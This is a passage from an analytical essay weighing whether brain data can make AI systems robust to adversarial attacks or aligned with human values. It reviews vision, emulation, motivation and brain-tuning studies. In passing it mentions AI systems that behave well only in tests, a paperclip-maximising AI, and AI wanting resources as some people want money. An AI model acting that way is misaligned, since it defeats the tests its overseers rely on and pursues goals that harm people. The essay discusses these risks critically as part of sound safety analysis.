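So a network can become considerably more robust from clean examples alone if it learns how a robust system represents them. This is the best evidence that Tolias's idea could work in principle. But adversarial training, the easier method, still worked better, and combining the two added at most about one point to what it achieved alone. Mineault and colleagues estimate that developers could gain one point by roughly doubling the computing power they use for adversarial training. Brain data would have to cost less than that extra computing power to be worth collecting for this purpose.

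The simulation also makes the method look better than it would with real brain data, because the researchers could run the teacher as often as they liked and read every unit without error. When they moved to CIFAR-10 and added noise to the teacher's activity, the student's gain shrank and eventually disappeared.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose a neuron's response is a signal that depends on the image plus noise that differs on every viewing. The noise in two responses is unrelated, so on average it adds nothing to their overlap, but it does make each response larger. For a large group of neurons,

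measured similarity ≈ true similarity × signal / (signal + noise)

where signal and noise are measured as variances. If the two are equal, a true similarity of 0.8 comes out as 0.4 and one of 0.2 comes out as 0.1. Similar and dissimilar pairs now look much more alike. Each measurement also scatters around these averages, so training pushes the network to copy accidents.

Researchers can show each image ten times and average the responses, which cuts the noise to a tenth but takes ten times as long. A digital twin needs less recording time. It gives the same response to an image every time, and it learns what each neuron usually responds to by combining data from thousands of images. Li and colleagues checked this with 100 photographs they had shown repeatedly. Similarities from single viewings correlated at only 0.39 with the averages over repeated viewings, compared with 0.73 for the twin's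 similarities. Their classifier lost most of the benefit when they trained it on the raw data.

This is a real use for Tolias's twins, but a twin makes mistakes of its own, and a classifier trained on its predictions will copy those too.

### Is it the brain or the blur?

In the mouse study, Li and colleagues said they didn't know which aspect of the neural data made the method work, and called this the most important question. Tolias and several of his co-authors returned to it in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023). They concluded that the method worked largely because the network came to rely on low spatial frequencies, which are the broad patches of light and dark in an image, rather than on fine detail.

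They tested this with hybrid pictures that combined the broad patches of one photograph with the fine detail of another, for example a cat and a truck. They then varied the frequency that separated coarse from fine. An ordinary network began to favour the coarse photograph when it supplied the lowest 53% of the frequency range, while the network trained with mouse data did so at 37%.

Blurring should help because random noise differs from pixel to pixel, so averaging nine neighbouring pixels cuts it to about a third while preserving broad shapes. The adversarial changes that fool ordinary networks are mostly fine-grained too. The researchers therefore put a simple blur in front of an ordinary classifier, which became about as robust as several networks with purpose-built defences. V1 neurons in the mouse experiment preferred patterns that repeat about three times across an image, compared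 with about 16 times in the monkey experiment, so part of what the network learned from the mouse data was to blur images.

The monkey data may contribute more than a preference for coarse information. The shift towards coarse information was much smaller, from 43% to 38%, and Safarani and colleagues found that their network put more emphasis on the striking parts of a scene, such as the edges of the main object. But the monkey data also gave a smaller benefit. In the 2023 tests, it increased the size of the change an attacker needed by about 37%, while the mouse data, whose effect is easier to reproduce with a blur, more than doubled it. The two experiments used different networks and images, so this comparison is rough.

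In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) found that the twin's similarities had a correlation of 0.83 with a crude comparison of the photographs' pixels. So they kept the penalty but replaced the mouse's similarities with a simple rule. The network should treat two photographs as the same if they match closely pixel by pixel, as opposites if one resembles a negative of the other, and as unrelated otherwise. This worked as well as the neural data against random noise and one of the main attacks, but neither method helped against another attack.

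Attias and colleagues present this as a success for neuroscience because they started from a method inspired by the brain. That's a reasonable account of the history, but the result undercuts the claim that the mouse recordings gave the network a bias it could not easily have got elsewhere.

*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that robust networks match macaque V1 better than other networks do in the spatial frequencies they prefer, which fits the blur explanation. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with two later visual areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, and found the networks no more brain-like than ordinary ones. A network can therefore become robust without becoming more like the parts of the brain that recognize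 objects. Robustness also doesn't guarantee that a network will sort objects as people do, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

### How brain data compares with the best defence

Most of these experiments used small networks and small images, and their methods are old by AI standards. Mineault and colleagues also point out that most of the studies compared their networks with undefended ones. The relevant comparison for safety is with the best available defence.

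That defence is far from perfect. As of April 2025, according to Mineault and colleagues, the most robust networks on CIFAR-10 had taken about as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and were still less robust than people. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, they cited a prediction that matching people would take orders of magnitude more computing power than GPT-4. This leaves room for neuroscience to help, though nobody has shown that it can close the gap.

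These results fit Mineault and colleagues' view that the direct path from neural data to robustness is narrow. The blur and pixel studies give some support to their other hope, that the brain could inspire new algorithms, because both began with brain data and ended with a simple rule that anyone can use. So far, though, engineers could have found such rules without the brain, and the rules are less effective than adversarial training against strong attacks.

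To find a better one, researchers may need different recordings. Nearly all of these experiments used the brain's responses to clean images, which reveal little about how the brain copes with an attack. Mineault and colleagues recommend also showing animals adversarial images and measuring how the resulting disturbance changes from one stage of the visual system to the next. If it fades at some stage, that stage would be a good place to look for the mechanism.

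## Whether brain-likeness brings human values, and whether the work speeds up AI

Even if the vision experiments had worked perfectly and researchers could build an AI system that sees as reliably as a person, the argument for alignment would still need a reason to think that human values come with brain-like processing, or that researchers can copy those values too.

### The constraint argument

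Mineault and colleagues suggest such a reason when they discuss embodied digital twins. They write that only a small proportion of the systems that could behave intelligently would behave in safe, human-compatible ways. Biological constraints rule some of these systems out. If a model has to reproduce neural activity, control a realistic body and perhaps respect the brain's wiring, those that remain may be mostly safe. Mineault and colleagues add that this premise "will need careful examination".

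Shrinking the set of possible systems is not enough. Say that there are 1,000 possible intelligent systems, of which 10 are safe. If matching brain data rules out 90% of both kinds, 100 systems remain and one is safe, so the odds are no better than before. If it keeps half of the safe systems and only a tenth of the unsafe ones, 5 safe and 99 unsafe systems remain, and the safe share rises from 1% to about 5%. In general,

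odds of safety afterwards = odds before × (share of safe systems kept / share of unsafe systems kept)

Data from the visual cortex may rule out systems that crash in snowstorms. For values, though, the last ratio is probably close to 1, because a model of the visual cortex doesn't describe motives.

To raise the ratio, researchers would need data that differ between good and bad conduct, which means recording the circuits for reward and social behaviour while animals or people cooperate, compete and face temptation. Mineault and colleagues recommend recording groups of interacting animals, and also people playing games that involve ethics and cooperation, for at least ten hours each. They mention Diplomacy, a board game in which players make alliances and often betray them. The mice in Tolias's largest dataset watched videos with their heads fixed, so researchers can learn very little from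 those recordings about how a mouse treats other mice.

### Copying a whole person

The constraints are tightest if researchers copy everything. Whole brain emulation means simulating a person's brain in enough detail to reproduce the mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons in 2014 for thinking this a safer route to human-level AI than the alternatives, and Mineault and colleagues see a flaw in each:

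1. **Mutual understanding.** We have long experience of people, so we could reason about an emulation's behaviour, and it could reason about ours. But emulations might run much faster than brains, and nobody has experience of a person who does a year's thinking in a morning.
2. **Inherited values.** An emulation should have motives like ours. But ours include aggression and the desire for power.
3. **Slower takeoff.** Emulation requires massive investment in scanning equipment, so people would see it coming and could prepare. But rough simulations might help to build better ones, and progress could then accelerate unexpectedly.

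The third reason also depends on scanning staying expensive, but the current cost is a poor basis for forecasting. Mineault and colleagues estimate that mapping the wiring of one human brain with electron microscopes would cost 20 to 59 trillion dollars, but they think new optical methods could bring this below one billion within ten years.

They reply that emulations don't have to be perfectly safe, only safer than other routes to human-level AI. That is the right test, but the other routes have changed since 2014. Language models also learn to imitate people, using text instead of brains, so they could pick up human values in a similar way. Defenders of emulation now have to show that copying the brain adds something beyond copying human writing.

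Bostrom's reasons also apply only to whole minds. A digital twin of the visual cortex has no personality for us to understand and inherits no values, so Bostrom's reasons don't support Tolias's own work.

### Copying only the good parts

Mineault and colleagues would copy only selected human traits, because humans wage war, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate. They would copy robust perception, cooperation and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others think and want. They also consider copying an exemplary person, such as Gandhi, but point out that even identical twins can lead very different lives.

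Useful mechanisms for perception are fairly easy to select. Even without a complete theory of vision, researchers can measure whether a network still recognizes a dog in heavy noise, keep the mechanisms that help, and drop the rest.

It is much harder to argue that brain-likeness brings good conduct. Theory of mind can help a swindler choose a victim as well as help a nurse comfort a patient. Cooperation can also serve bad ends, since armies and criminal gangs depend on it. Whether these abilities do good depends on the motives that direct them, so copying the abilities alone leaves out what matters for alignment.

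Researchers could still make some progress without a full theory. They could switch off a circuit in mice, see whether the animals become less sociable, and gradually learn which circuits matter. They could also build several candidate systems and discard those that behave badly in tests. But the second method can be used on any AI system, brain-like or not, and its usual weakness is that a system may behave well only in the tests.

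The roadmap's goal of copying only the brain's beneficial properties is also in tension with its own warnings. Mineault and colleagues write that it is "very difficult to forecast" which of the brain's properties are critical for safety, and warn that a narrow bet could miss crucial details. If they can't tell which properties matter, they can't reliably select them. Copying more of the brain lowers the risk of missing a beneficial property but raises the risk of including a harmful one.

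### Where motives come from

Some researchers would start from motives. Mineault and colleagues summarize a proposal by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem includes the neocortex and, by his rough estimate, makes up 96% of the brain. It starts with almost no knowledge and learns during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed by the genes and sends the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem. A child uses her learning subsystem to work out what a biscuit is and how to reach the top shelf, while her steering subsystem makes sugar rewarding.

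Byrnes holds that all human goals come ultimately from "relatively simple, genetically hardcoded circuits" in the steering subsystem. If he is right, an AI system could learn just as the cortex does and still be callous, because it could understand that someone was suffering without having any drive to care. The visual cortex, which Tolias studies, belongs to the learning subsystem, so on this view even a perfect copy of it would contribute nothing to an AI system's goals. Byrnes wants researchers to work out the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, edit them, and install them in AI.

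In earlier work, Mineault and colleagues make a similar division, describing brains in terms of architecture, learning rules and objectives. They trace the approach partly to a 2016 article by Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording. Marblestone later co-signed the roadmap with Tolias. By this division, Tolias's 2019 argument has a gap, because its examples of inductive bias were architecture and learning rule and did not include objectives, which concern what a learner is trying to achieve.

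Byrnes's plan also has difficulties because human drives are numerous, change over a lifetime, and often weaken once satisfied. Mineault and colleagues think this weakening could make an AI safer. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. They suggest that an AI with drives like ours would lose interest long before that. But some human drives never switch off fully. They note that thirst does switch off, while hunger persists because the body can store fat, and they mention speculation that the brain processes money much as it processes food. A humanlike drive would not make an AI safer if it led the AI to want resources the way some people want money.

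Upbringing also matters. A young songbird memorizes its tutor's song, and its dopamine neurons then fire in bursts when its own singing sounds better than expected. The bird now finds it rewarding to meet a standard it learned from another bird. Mineault and colleagues think people may acquire cultural values in a similar way. If so, an AI with the right innate drives would still need something like the right upbringing.

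Finally, it is hard to infer motives from behaviour. Suppose that a person helps a stranger whenever

a × (benefit to the stranger) + b × (approval from onlookers) > cost of helping

Let the benefit and the approval both be 5, and the cost 3. Anna cares only about the stranger (a = 1, b = 0), and Ben cares only about approval (a = 0, b = 1). Both help on a crowded street, so data from crowded streets can't distinguish them. An AI system that learned its values from that data could turn out like either of them. On an empty street, the approval falls to zero, so Anna still helps but Ben doesn't.

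Brain recordings might show which motive is at work. Mineault and colleagues propose combining behavioural data with recordings of dopamine neurons, which signal the difference between expected and actual reward. Other brain data have been less informative about objectives. In one study they cite, a model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain activity of people who spoke only English. Those people were not translating German, so a good match to brain activity doesn't reveal the brain's objective.

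Anthony Zador, another co-author, contributed a different proposal to the roadmap, which is to train AI systems through stages that mirror evolution, from simple movement to social life. He calls the hoped-for result "AI domestication". He argues that dogs can live with us because they share our basic neural circuits for social behaviour. Those shared circuits made domestication possible, but wolves are social mammals too, and people still had to breed them for tameness over many generations.

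### Training language models on brain scans

There is one direct test of whether brain data can improve a model's moral judgement, and it found no benefit. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, used brain scans of people who had read short stories about moral, immoral and neutral acts and rated each act on a four-point scale. The researchers trained four small language models to predict the scans, to answer everyday moral questions from a benchmark called ETHICS, or to do both. The table shows average accuracy on the benchmark's standard test:

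| Model | Trained on ETHICS only | Trained on ETHICS and scans |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% |

Two models did slightly better with the scans and two did worse. The differences mean little, because results varied widely between training runs and some averages come from only three or four runs. The training also didn't make the models significantly more brain-like. For BERT-large, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity fell from 0.217 to 0.213. The models predicted activity no better in regions linked to moral reasoning than in visual regions, the control.

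This is weak evidence against the idea. The models were small even for 2024, and both Karpov and colleagues and Mineault and colleagues suspect that there was too little brain data. But a success would also have shown less than it seems, because ETHICS tests whether a model can tell right from wrong. A dishonest person can pass such a test, and a model that scored 100% might still lack any tendency to do what is right.

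Brain data have worked better for language itself. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) trained three kinds of speech model to predict the brain scans of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories, a method they call brain-tuning. The models improved at recognizing speech and at several other language tasks, although the added data amounted to less than 0.7% of their original training data. Training on scans shuffled so that they no longer matched the stories did not produce these gains.

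The exception was recognizing emotion in a voice, where one kind of model improved slightly and the other two got slightly worse. Moussa and colleagues point out that this task depends mostly on tone, so it provides little evidence about whether brain-tuning could teach a model to understand feelings. None of their tasks involved moral choices. A follow-up, *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025), is also about speech.

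Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, did the reverse by training text models to become worse at predicting brain scans of people reading stories while still predicting words well. They trained one part of each model to predict the scans and the rest of the model to make that part fail. For comparison, they trained other models in the same way with the scans in the wrong order. On more than 200 language datasets, the models that had lost their match to the brain generally did worse, especially in grammar and meaning, though the results for GPT-2 were weaker and less consistent.

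Merlin and Toneva conclude that a match to the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. Their results also fit the more modest interpretation that a scan of someone reading reflects the grammar and meaning of the text, so a model that loses the information needed to predict the scan will probably lose some grammar and meaning too. They mention safety only as something other researchers hope for, citing Mineault and colleagues, and don't test it.

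Mineault and colleagues also ask when brain data would be worth collecting, given that asking people questions is much cheaper. Speech conveys about 39 bits per second. The best brain scanner result they list for decoding text is about 7 bits per second, and electrodes inside the brain reach about 13 for speech. Scans would therefore have to provide something that people can't or won't report, such as malice or an intention to deceive. Providing such information is the best case for using brain data in alignment. But to train a model to recognize malice from scans, researchers would first need scans that they knew to show malice, and the people scanned, who are best placed to label them, would have a reason to lie.

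### Could the research make AI more powerful?

Even if brain research makes AI safer, it could also make AI more powerful sooner, leaving people less time to solve the remaining safety problems. Tolias has signed documents with different priorities on this. He co-wrote the white paper *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022), which calls for investment in NeuroAI "to accelerate progress in AI". He and his 26 co-authors hope for artificial agents that match human capabilities and perhaps surpass them.

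Their main goal is an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave like the real one. An artificial beaver, for instance, would have to build a dam. They also want to learn from the brain's efficiency. They say that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, used more than 1,000 megawatt-hours of energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so that much energy could power one for about 5,700 years. Copying even part of this efficiency would let companies train much larger models for the same money.

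In the 2024 roadmap, by contrast, Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that NeuroAI has historically aimed at capabilities, and they prefer methods that improve safety "while not drastically increasing capability". This rule is sensible, but several of their own proposals fit it poorly. They describe embodied digital twins as a possible "alternative path toward highly capable AI", and Zador hopes his evolutionary training will produce systems that need less data and act more autonomously. Tools for looking inside AI systems fit the rule better, because they are mainly used to check what a system is doing.

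Neuroscience has helped AI capabilities before. Zador and colleagues point out that the networks behind the breakthrough in image recognition drew on studies of the cat's visual system, and that reinforcement learning drew on studies of how animals learn. The clearest gains in the recent language experiments are also in capability, with speech models that recognize words better, and nobody has yet shown a comparable gain in safety. But the models were small, so these results are little evidence that brain data will speed up progress on the leading AI systems.

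One reply is that robustness is itself a form of safety. A car that recognizes a child in a snowstorm is both more capable and less likely to kill someone. This reply is convincing for accidents but less so for AI systems with bad goals, because robustness would also help them pursue those goals in unfamiliar situations.

Another reply is that AI now advances with little help from neuroscience, so the research can't speed it up much. This reply has good support. Zador and colleagues themselves complained in 2022 that most machine learning research was "following its own path", building on decades-old neuroscience. Two years later, Paul Middlebrooks said in his introduction to an interview with Zador for The Transmitter (2024) that neuroscientists were still discussing whether they had anything of value to offer AI engineers, and AI has improved enormously since then.

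But this reply also weakens the case for the research. If AI developers have so little use for neuroscience, it is hard to see how it will make their systems safe, especially when brain data grow so much more slowly than computing power. Neuroscience might still contribute to safety in areas that companies neglect, such as the design of an AI system's motives, but that doesn't much help the case for Tolias's own work. Every maker of self-driving cars already wants vision that works in a snowstorm, so if the brain has a better method, companies will adopt it for its capabilities as well as its safety.
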